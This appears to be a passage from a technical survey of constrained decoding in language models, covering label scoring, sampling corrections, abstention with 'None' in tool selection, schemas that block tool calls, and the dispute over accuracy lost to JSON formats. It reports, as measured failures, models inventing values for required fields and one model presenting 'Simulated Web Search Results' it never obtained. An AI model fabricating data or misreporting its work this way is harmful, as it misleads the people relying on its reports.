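An exact mask never changes a greedy answer that was already permitted, because the most probable token at each step stays the most probable, so it cannot turn a correct greedy answer into a wrong one. It can, however, replace an invalid answer with a wrong label that looks valid. An inexact mask can do more damage. For example, GENRE's tree may block the model's preferred way of splitting the right answer into tokens.

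### Scoring every label

When the list is short, the simplest correction is to compute the probability of each complete label, so that the program doesn't choose "New" before computing the probability of "York". The program runs the model on each label and multiplies the token probabilities, including the probability of the token that ends the answer. This gives 0.06 for "New York" and 0.40 for "Boston". The program can then return the more probable label, or divide both probabilities by their sum and sample from the resulting conditional distribution.

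A program must not skip forced tokens to save time, because it would then compute the masked result instead of the conditional one. Cook and Song saved most of the computation on Banking77 by scoring labels only where they diverge. In the office example, the same shortcut would skip "York", since no other permitted label begins with "New", and so leave out the 0.10 that makes New York unlikely.

Many programs also adjust scores for length, because each additional token usually lowers a label's total probability. By default, SGLang's *choices methods* average the log-probability over a label's tokens. This can favour long words whose endings are predictable. According to the documentation, even strong models fail when asked to choose the capital of France from "Paris" and "Antidisestablishmentarianism". If the first token of a six-token label has probability 0.01 and the other five are certain,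 the label's total probability is 0.01, but its geometric mean per token is $0.01^{1/6} \approx 0.46$, which is higher than Boston's 0.40.

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes alternatives. One averages the log-probability over bytes instead of tokens, so the result doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits a label. Another subtracts the label's log-probability without the question, to measure how much more likely the question makes the label. Both may improve accuracy on some tasks, but neither gives the label's probability under the model, which conditioning requires.

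This approach takes a lot of computation when the list is long. GENRE's models choose from 5.9 million Wikipedia titles, which average 7.7 tokens each, so a program would have to score about 45 million tokens for every question, or somewhat fewer if it reused the scores for openings that titles share.

### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues instead estimate the chance of a valid ending from samples the decoder has already drawn. Their method, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask and treats every permitted opening as certain to lead to a valid answer. After each answer, it goes back over the path and lowers its estimates by the probability that the mask blocked.

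In the office example, the first sample is "New York" with probability 0.60. If it is, the decoder lowers its estimate for "New" from 1 to 0.10, because only 0.10 of the probability after "New" was permitted. The next sample is then "Boston" with probability 0.87. If the first sample is "Boston", the estimate for "New" stays at 1 and the probabilities for the next sample are still 0.60 and 0.40. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows.

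A realistic grammar has far more openings, and convergence can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each problem with Mistral-7B, and on some problems the distribution had barely moved towards the target after all of them. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can exclude an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length.

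Moving closer to the model's own preferences did not always produce more correct answers. On a problem that required a short program to combine names, ASAp returned 1,588 correct programs in 2,000 samples, while the ordinary mask returned 12. On another, which required a program to extract last names, ASAp returned 285 and the mask returned 1,526. Among the reported string-handling problems, ASAp had more correct samples than the mask on five and fewer on eight. On problems about fixed-length binary numbers, it had more on six and fewer on one.

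Slow convergence may explain some of the losses, but even exact conditioning can lower accuracy, because it restores the model's preferences among the permitted answers and those preferences can be wrong. If the letter had belonged in New York, masking would have given the right answer 60 percent of the time and conditioning only 13 percent.

A newer method does the learning in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from the candidate token and the decoder's position in the grammar. During generation, the decoder multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

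They tested the method, SHIM, on 14 grammars for expressions over binary numbers. They measured the distance from the conditional distribution with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and about 0.48 between the last two columns of the office table. The times are averages per output.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 0.16 | 2.97 |
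| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.52 |

With so few samples, ASAp ended up further from the target than the ordinary mask. On the full grammar for SQL, a database query language, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output. SHIM took a few seconds, but it came closer to the target than the mask did on only three of the four SQL queries that Özgü and colleagues tried. They measured closeness to the model's distribution but not how often the answers were correct.

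SHIM may work better for formats than for label sets, because its prediction depends on the grammar and the candidate token but not directly on the input. Whether the model would follow "New" with "Jersey" depends on the letter's contents, so a single correction for "New" would be too strong for some letters and too weak for others.

### Several answers in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the bias within a single request by developing several partial answers, called particles, at the same time. In the version that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe, the program repeats three steps:

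1. It extends each unfinished particle by one token, using the ordinary mask.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the permitted probability at that step.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies strong particles and drops weak ones.

With ten particles, about six begin with "New" and four with "Boston". At the second step, the six become "New York" and their weights fall to 0.10 each, while the four "Boston" particles keep a weight of 1. Boston's share of the total weight is then $4/(0.6+4)$, or 87 percent, which is the correct share.

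The correction can only reweight answers that at least one particle has reached. Suppose 99 percent of the model's probability lay on answers beginning with "New". In 90 percent of runs, all ten particles would start with "New" and end as "New York", so the program would have no "Boston" particle to copy. Loula and colleagues note that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the masked and conditional distributions.

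In their tests with ten particles, reweighting helped moderately. When Llama 3.1 8B translated questions into SQL, accuracy was 53.1 percent without a constraint, 55.9 with a mask, and 59.7 with a mask and weights. Adding resampling and a check that each column in a query belongs to one of the queried tables raised accuracy to 62.0. On a task of stating an agent's goal in a formal language, the weights made no significant difference, with 8.6 percent correct without them and 8.3 with them.

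Better estimates at the first step reduce the number of particles required. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to approximate the language model. Its simplicity makes it possible to calculate the chance of a valid ending for constraints that a finite-state machine can express. If the approximation is good, the decoder gives "New" a low probability from the start. This requires training and running a second model.

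A related approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeatedly revises one complete answer. According to *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025), this method can converge quickly on structured tasks, whereas sequential Monte Carlo uses a GPU's parallel hardware well but needs more memory.

### Choosing among six million titles

For large label sets, *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* proposes a simpler method called DISC. The decoder draws a complete label under the mask and multiplies together the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. It accepts the label with a probability equal to that product, and otherwise draws again. New York is drawn 60 percent of the time and accepted in 10 percent of those draws, so the probability of drawing and accepting it is 0.06. Boston is drawn 40 percent of the time and always accepted, so its probability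 is 0.40. Accepted labels therefore follow exactly the model's distribution conditional on the output being a permitted label.

In this case, a draw passes 46 percent of the time on average, the same rate at which unmasked answers would be valid. DISC therefore needs as many attempts as sampling without a mask and discarding invalid answers, but has the advantage that even its rejected draws are valid labels. After $K$ rejections, the decoder draws $K$ more labels and picks one with probability proportional to its product, so it always returns a valid label. The result approaches the conditional distribution as $K$ grows, which is why the paper calls the method asymptotically unbiased.

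The experiments used GENRE's models to link names to Wikipedia titles on six datasets and to retrieve documents on eleven. They also used Llama 3.2 3B, with three examples in the prompt, to find entries in the DBpedia knowledge base and to find articles relevant to claims about climate. The metric differs between rows, but a higher score is always better.

| Task | No mask | Prefix tree | DISC, K = 2 | DISC, K = 4 |
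|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking names, first model | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Linking names, second model | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| Retrieving documents | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.637 | 0.640 |
| DBpedia entries | 0.340 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.735 |
| Climate claims | 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.294 | 0.295 |

DISC did better than the prefix tree in every row, and on most tasks two draws were enough for nearly all of the gain. The improvement on DBpedia is probably smaller than it looks. With $K = 1$, DISC should score the same as the prefix tree, but it scored 0.640 instead of 0.600. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the correction, such as chance in a set of only 400 questions.

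The extra draws take time, which is partly offset by a faster way of checking tokens. The GPU looks up the 50 most probable tokens in a sorted list of all the labels, instead of following a prefix tree on the CPU. On DBpedia, the prefix tree took 172 seconds, while DISC took 20 with $K = 1$ and 77 with $K = 4$. On the climate claims, the tree took 235 seconds and DISC took 305 with $K = 4$, because the extra draws added more time than the faster lookup saved.

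All these scores come from sampling. Beam search is a remedy that needs less computation. It keeps the best few partial answers at each step instead of committing to one. With two beams, the decoder can keep both "New" and "Boston" after the first step. If it ranks them by the model's original probabilities, it then compares 0.06 with 0.40 and returns Boston. On the name-linking task, the second model scored 0.807 with two beams and $K = 1$, more than the 0.789 that DISC reached with $K = 4$ and no beam search. Adding a second draw to the two beams raised the score only to 0.809.

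## Choosing a tool when none fits

Correcting the distortion between labels doesn't help when the label set contains no right answer. Suppose a program uses a model to classify a reviewer's opinion of a phone's battery as "positive", "negative" or "neutral". If the review never mentions the battery, the mask still forces the model to pick one of the three labels, and all of them are false. Even "neutral" reports a lukewarm opinion that the reviewer never expressed.

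*PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on forms that asked for information deliberately left out of the input. When the schema required every field and offered no way to decline, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and nine open models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters invented an answer in every trial. Under this schema, a prompt instruction not to invent answers had no effect on four of six models.

The type of field mattered, though. GPT-5.5 picked a sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it did not invent a customer quote in any of 20. The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write a disclaimer instead.

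### Ways to decline

The usual remedy is to add a permitted value that means "no answer", such as "None" in a list of labels. OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs* explains that developers using the service must mark every field as required, but can let a field hold either a normal value or null. The guide also warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it in the prompt to return empty values in that case. This works only if the schema permits an empty value.

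A required field that can be null is also easier to interpret than an optional field. If the model leaves out an optional field, a program can't tell whether the document lacked the information or the model overlooked it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes null from a missing field. It counts a missing field as an omission if the document contains the value, and any value as a hallucination if the correct answer is null.

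When the whole input is unsuitable, the model needs a way to reject the entire form. In a forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported that GPT-5.2 had filled in an invoice form from an empty input. The developer saw this on OpenAI's test page but could not reproduce it by calling the model directly. Another user recommended having the model first choose between the invoice form and a short record labelled "insufficient_info". The choice has to come early because once the model has written `"invoice_number":`, it must supply a number.

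### Ten tools plus "None"

Adding "None" to the allowed answers helps only if the model still chooses it when a mask restricts its output. Tool selection tests this well because "None" is often the correct answer. A program gives the model a request and a list of tools, such as a weather service and a currency converter, and the model either names a tool to run or answers "None".

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, took 200 queries from MetaTool, a benchmark of tool selection. Each query came in two versions. One listed ten tools including the right one, and the other listed ten different tools, none of them suitable. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. Lee tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on English queries and on Korean translations, leaving the tool names and descriptions in English. Each model answered under three conditions:

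- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens, which left room for an explanation.
- **One line:** the model wrote without a mask, but the program stopped it at the first line break.
- **Masked:** the model had one line, and the mask permitted only the ten tool names and "None".

With greedy decoding and five runs of everything, this came to 36,000 requests.

The one-line condition is needed because a mask usually both limits which words the model can write and ends the answer as soon as a permitted name is complete. Someone who compared only free and masked answers would attribute both effects to the list of names. Comparing free with one-line answers shows the effect of the shorter answer, and comparing one-line with masked answers shows the effect of the list.

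Lee counted an abstention as correct if the answer contained "None" with no tool name before it. For the other version of the query, the answer had to name the right tool and no other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and language | No tool fits: free | One line | Masked | A tool fits: free | One line | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
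| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Even with "None" on the list, masking answers lowered correct abstention by 8.8 to 29.5 points compared with free answers in four of the six rows. The changes in the other two rows, −0.5 and +1.5 points, were too small to distinguish from zero.

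The smallest model's results show why the one-line condition was necessary. In Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct abstention by 20 points and the list of names raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and masked answers would have shown almost no effect. In English, both changes lowered abstention, and the list alone reduced it from 59.0 to 35.5 percent.

Tool selection improved from free to masked answers in every row. The 4B model's gains of about 60 points are misleading, because most of the improvement came from limiting it to one line. Its free answers often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong. In English, restricting answers to the list then added only 5.9 points.

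Whether masking is worthwhile depends on how often no tool fits. In English, it raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 points on requests with a suitable tool and lowered it by 29.5 points on the rest. Overall accuracy therefore rises only if fewer than about 37 percent of requests have no suitable tool. Even then, a false call may do more harm than a missed one, for example if the tool sends a payment.

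The percentages may not carry over to other prompts. When no tool fitted, the prompt contained two worked examples with the answer "None", which probably encouraged abstention. When a tool did fit, it was always first on the list. But all three conditions in each row used the same prompts, so these features cannot explain the differences between the conditions.

### How a permitted "None" can lose

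A mask can turn a refusal into a tool call even when "None" is permitted. Suppose a user asks a legal question, the list of tools includes a weather service called WeatherTool, and, for simplicity, each name is one token.

| First token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| I (as in "I see no suitable tool, so None") | 0.50 | 0 |
| WeatherTool | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 |

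Without a mask, greedy decoding starts with "I" and then declines, but with the mask it calls the weather service. The model put most of its probability on declining, but the mask removed the more likely wording, as it did with "The Boston office".

The mask can also correct an answer. Across all three models and both languages, Lee found 698 cases in which no tool suited the query, the one-line answer was wrong, and the masked answer was correctly "None". In 545 of these cases, the one-line output contained no readable answer. Lee found no case among the 698 in which the scoring rule about word order had rejected a correct decision. The mask therefore mostly replaced unreadable text with a valid answer, and Lee concludes that it repaired the output without improving the model's judgement.

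The accuracies in the table imply that the mask also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into errors, so it caused more errors than it fixed on these queries. Lee had predicted that the mask would do more harm in Korean than in English. Among queries that each model had correctly declined in both languages with one-line answers, the mask did more harm in English for the 0.6B and 4B models, and there was no clear difference for the 1.7B model.

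### Blocked probability as a warning

In the legal example, the mask blocked 0.50 of the probability at the first step. This blocked probability is one minus the permitted probability. If it is high, then before running any tool, a program could ask a person to check the request or let the model answer freely.

Lee reports a threshold at a blocked probability of 0.48, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.52. Blocked probability did not predict the harm to an individual query below this threshold, but the harm grew steeply above it. The legal example would fall just above the threshold.

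Lee's more detailed results fit a single threshold poorly. For the 1.7B model in English, the share of correct abstentions that the mask broke already rose steeply below 0.48:

| Blocked probability | Abstentions broken |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.03 | 13.6% |
| 0.07–0.13 | 30.0% |
| 0.13–0.20 | 43.8% |
| 0.20–0.33 | 61.5% |
| 0.33–0.40 | 100% |

These figures cover only queries that the models had correctly declined in their one-line answers in both languages, and some of the groups are small. On such queries, blocked probability predicted lost abstentions for the 1.7B and 4B models but not for the 0.6B model.

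A high blocked probability is a sign that the mask may have changed the answer, but the masked answer isn't necessarily wrong. As blocked probability rose, repairs also became more common, and the mask's average effect on abstention became more favourable in all six combinations of model and language. A developer would need to find a useful threshold for each model and prompt.

The first row of the table is puzzling because an exact mask leaves permitted greedy answers unchanged, so almost no abstentions should break when less than 3 percent of the probability is blocked. A leading space may explain this. The prompt ends with "tool:", after which a model would naturally write a space before "None". Lee's measure counts names with and without the space as permitted, but if the grammar accepted only "None" without it, the mask would have blocked some correct answers because of their spacing.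 A grammar that also accepted the space might then remove part of the measured harm.

The prompt format also affects the measure. Lee ran the main experiment on plain text that the model continued, but most deployed systems use a chat format. In that format, the models tended to start by repeating "tool:", which the mask would block. The median blocked probability rose to between 0.85 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.48 would flag most requests. The repeated "tool:" is only a different layout of the answer, like the bullet points that Cook and Song found.

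### Schemas that block tool calls

A mask over tool names can make a model call a tool it doesn't need, and a schema for the final answer can prevent a call it does need. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports the second problem in a working system that analysed trade inquiries. The model was supposed to look up the buyer and then write a report in JSON.

Li and colleagues tested seven models on an inquiry from a lighting importer, with a web search and a knowledge base as tools. Without a schema, every model called a tool in all five runs. With a schema, the six open models (20 to 397 billion parameters) made no calls, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini still used the tools. Five runs on one inquiry is a small test, but they got the same result with more than 200 other queries on one of the Qwen models.

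They traced the cause in SGLang, where XGrammar enforced the schema. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, `<`. The schema requires the output to start with an opening brace, `{`, so the mask blocks the bracket at the first step. The bracket is legal later, inside a JSON string, but there it is only text and cannot start a tool call. Any call format that doesn't begin with a brace would fail the same way.

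The resulting reports can look complete. Qwen3.5-122B gave "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background, although it had not searched the web. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, returned empty lists. Some reports contained a field indicating that a search was necessary. A program that checked only the schema would accept all of these reports.

Turning on a setting that makes tool calls compulsory did not help. Further training, with up to 6,000 examples, did not help either, because the mask blocks the bracket after the model has computed its scores. Separating the two stages worked. The model first called its tools without a schema, then wrote the report with the schema on and the tools off. Tool use returned to 100 percent and every report still fitted the schema, but this required an extra run of the model.

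Another solution is a grammar that lets the model start with either a tool call or a JSON answer. *XGrammar-2* supports the call formats of the major models and can apply a different schema once the model has named a tool. OpenAI also enforces schemas with masks, so GPT-5.4-mini probably kept calling tools because its grammar allowed tool calls. Li and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation.

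### Larger models

Some of these failures don't depend on a model's size, because they follow from what the grammar permits. If the schema has no value for "no answer", a larger model cannot write one, and GPT-5.5 did no better on the required sentiment field than the small models. The grammar also blocked tool calls from models with up to 397 billion parameters.

The harm from masking is much harder to predict when "None" is permitted. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) also used MetaTool and tested slightly larger models. They enforced a JSON format whose list of tools included "None". The table shows how often each model correctly declined.

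| Model | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 66.2% |

The mask helped both Llama models, which had often failed to decline without it, and hurt the Qwen model that had declined most reliably. Lee found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of sixteen models. For each additional ten points of correct abstention in a model's one-line answers, the effect of the list was about six points less favourable. This is partly because a model that already declines correctly has less room to improve and more room to get worse. Still, the pattern suggests that a model's accuracy without the mask is a better guide than its size to whether the mask will help.

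A mask could also raise or lower the rate of correct abstention in larger models. Without a mask, Lee and colleagues measured rates of 63.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, 76.3 for GPT-4.1-mini, 84.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1-nano reached 99.0 percent, but it chose the right tool only 53 to 57 percent of the time on the benchmark's two single-tool tasks, so it may have answered "None" too often. Lee and colleagues did not test any of these models with a mask, and newer models may behave differently.

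In Lee's experiment, the abstention rate in English was lower with masked answers than with free ones, by 29.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 26.5 at 1.7 billion and 8.8 at 4 billion. The drop may continue to shrink in larger models, but three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend. Lee also used a single constraint engine and advises against applying the numbers to another engine without measuring again. A developer with a larger model would have to run the same three conditions on their own prompts, including requests that no tool can handle.

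## Reasoning tasks and the dispute over lost accuracy

A model can name a tool or a sentiment in one step, but it usually needs several steps to solve an arithmetic problem. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether constrained decoding makes models worse at such problems. Much of the disagreement arises because some experiments changed only the mask, while others also changed the prompt, the layout of the answer or the amount of reasoning allowed.

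### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute. Its tasks included GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. The models answered in ordinary text, in JSON requested by the prompt, or in JSON mode, a setting several providers offer to make the output valid JSON. A second model then extracted each final answer so that layout errors would not count as wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

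| Model | Arithmetic: text | JSON by prompt | JSON mode | Last letters: text | JSON by prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

In classification, by contrast, accuracy was higher with stricter formats. When Gemini had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, it was right 41.6 percent of the time when answering in text, 60.3 percent when prompted to answer in JSON, and 84.9 percent in JSON mode.

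Tam and colleagues found one cause of the collapse in accuracy on the last-letter task. Every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model wrote its reasoning too late to affect the answer. JSON mode ensures valid JSON but doesn't fix the order of the fields.

The prompted results are the best evidence for a real loss. They involve no mask, and Llama 3's accuracy on the last-letters task fell by 42 points even though only 0.15 percent of its replies failed to parse. A developer who switched from text to JSON with these prompts would have lost that accuracy, whatever the cause. Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 86.5 to 23.4 percent on arithmetic is less clear evidence, because 60 percent of its JSON replies failed to parse.

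Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which enforces a full schema. The model scored 91.7 percent on arithmetic with the schema and 94.6 percent in text. On last letters, it scored 86.1 percent with the schema and 83.1 percent in text. These differences are no larger than the variation between prompts, so even Tam and colleagues, whose paper started the dispute, found no consistent loss from enforcing a complete schema.

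### Why an early answer hurts

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives a small example in which the model has to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and the schema has a single field, `answer`. Dividing by 3 gives $2x-1=27$, so $2x=28$ and $x=14$. Under a mask that permitted both 14 and 27, the model wrote 27, the result of the first step. It gave 27 a probability of 0.46 and spread the rest over numbers such as 6, 28 and 84. When it could write an unconstrained draft before answering under the same mask, it gave 14 a probability of almost 1.

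A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it uses the tokens it has already written as input. Writing out intermediate steps therefore stores partial results and gives the model more computation before it answers. If the schema allows only the answer, the model has to produce it without those steps.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that a grammar permitting only the final answer can limit what a model can compute. Suppose the input is a map of one-way streets, and the model must output 1 if a driver can get from one place to another and 0 if not. It must determine whether a route exists while computing a single token, in a fixed number of layers. No such model can do this for every map, however large, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists widely believe to be different are the same. If the grammar allows reasoning before the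 answer, the model can in principle carry out a long computation one step per token, and the grammar can still require the final output to be 0 or 1.

The theorem covers finite sets of answers and inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict how many points a real model will lose on arithmetic. The same limit applies without a mask if the prompt makes the model answer in one token.

### The reply from the makers of Outlines

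Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, the company that makes Outlines. Kurt mainly objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for text and JSON mode. Their text prompt described the answer's layout. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 included the instruction "You must use the tool", but did not mention JSON, name a tool or list the fields.

Kurt also showed how much the scores depended on the extraction method. In one set of recorded text replies to the last-letter puzzle, a strict search pattern found the correct answer in 35 percent of replies, Tam and colleagues' extraction model in 57 percent, and a few looser patterns, which also accepted answers like "e-S-S-E", in 61 percent.

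Kurt then reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that described the JSON fields, included a worked example, and put the reasoning before the answer. On the last-letters task, the model scored 73 percent without a mask and 77 percent with one. The mask also raised accuracy from 77 to 78 percent on arithmetic and from 41 to 44 percent on tracking objects as people swap them.

This is a fairer test of the mask, because the prompt stays the same. It also suggests that asking for JSON need not lower accuracy, since the unmasked JSON replies scored above the text replies' 66 percent. But the gains from the mask are small. Four points on last letters is six of the 150 questions. Kurt also works for a company with an interest in the result. The mask required exactly four capital letters, so it did more than enforce the JSON layout.

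### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the accuracy lost by requesting a format separately from the accuracy lost by applying the mask. Six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They answered first with no required format, then with a prompt specifying JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt and a mask.

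Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask. The mask raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but not accuracy.

Asking for a format seems to lower accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning. About 71 percent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions, and the median change was a loss of 162 tokens. Where the length changed most in either direction, more than 40 percent of the answers that had been correct became wrong. The pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

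Newer commercial models mostly did not lose accuracy. When the prompt asked for a format, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average. But when a mask enforced an XML grammar, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

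Lee argues that the 1.6-point figure combines the effects of restricting the choice of tokens and ending the answer earlier, which the tool-selection test separated. That test did not involve mathematics, so it is unclear whether the two effects also partly cancel out in mathematical tasks.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* poses a more serious challenge. It made the same comparison on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and attributed the lost accuracy to the mask. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

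| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for JSON | Same prompt with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Here the request lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. The schema had a field for the solution steps, so a lack of room for reasoning doesn't explain the loss.

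Scoring might explain part of the lost accuracy. Answers on MATH500 often contain LaTeX commands such as `\frac`, which marks a fraction. Inside a JSON string, the model has to double the backslash. If it doesn't, the output is still valid JSON, but a program reads `\f` as a control character followed by "rac", and the answer won't match the key. Lee and colleagues found that fixed rules for extracting answers missed correct ones on this benchmark and exaggerated the loss, so they had a model judge the answers.

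In the same paper, the 14B model scored 58.6 percent on MATH500 when it solved each problem freely and then copied its solution into JSON under the mask, far below the 76.0 percent it reached with a plain prompt. The mask could not have affected reasoning that was already complete, so much of the remaining loss probably came from writing or scoring the answer. On GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, the same model scored 91.1 percent with the JSON prompt alone and 86.4 percent with a mask, a much smaller drop. The drop on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence that a mask damages reasoning by that much.

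### Three kinds of constraint

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published the most direct test of the mask, along with their proof that masking cannot make a permitted correct answer less likely when the prompt and reasoning stay the same. They used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. In their main comparisons, they changed only the mask and kept the prompt and expected format the same.

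They sort constraints by what each one excludes. A format constraint enforces only the layout, such as a JSON object with an `answer` field that can hold any text. A validity constraint also rules out answers that the task makes impossible, so a puzzle with four names might allow only four-letter answers. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model works towards the answer, for instance by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

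On the last-letter puzzle, the models reasoned in ordinary text and then gave the answer in JSON. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models.

| Model | No mask | Format | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

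Enforcing the format alone usually made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from requiring four letters, which raised accuracy by as much as 17.4 points, for Llama 3. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The mask prevented the answer from ending after three letters, and the model completed it as "oyaa". Another answer was "h e n e", and the mask blocked the spaces. With eight names instead of four, format and validity constraints together raised Llama 3 from 15.5 to 28.7 percent and Qwen3.5-27B from 79.5 to 83.9 percent.

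The rule helps when the model has worked out the right letters but makes a mistake writing them down. It permits any four letters, so it can't correct the answer when the model has misread a name.

Some other gains depend on how strict the format scoring is. When the models had to put their reasoning inside the JSON, a format mask raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on last letters from 23.1 to 86.7 percent and Gemma 2 9B's from 0 to 35.8 percent. Without the mask, many replies failed because the model wrote an explanation before the JSON or wrapped the JSON in Markdown code marks. Nguyen and colleagues count such a reply as wrong even if the answer is right, because neither the prompt nor the schema allows that layout.

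This accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues, who looked for the answer in any reply they couldn't parse and gave credit if it was correct. Under their scoring, fixing the format with a mask doesn't raise the score, so only the mask's drawbacks show. The stricter count suits software that accepts only bare JSON, while the more lenient one is closer to measuring whether the model solved the problem.

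Nguyen and colleagues used AIME 2026, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Every run they report used a mask to enforce the format and the range of valid answers, so the comparison shows only what happened when the mask also forced the opening "Let's think step by step".

| Model | Format and validity | With forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8 | 16.7 |
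| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.9 | 84.3 |

The contest has only 30 problems, so Qwen3.5-4B's loss of 6.6 points is about two problems, and scores varied by several points between runs. These results provide little evidence about reasoning constraints and none about whether a mask lowers accuracy on hard mathematics. The finding that constraints maintain or improve accuracy is based on school arithmetic and the letter puzzles.

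### Reasoning first and constraining later

People on both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model reason before it answers. The simplest way is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. A mask that enforces this order prevents the model from giving the answer first, as GPT-3.5 did in JSON mode.

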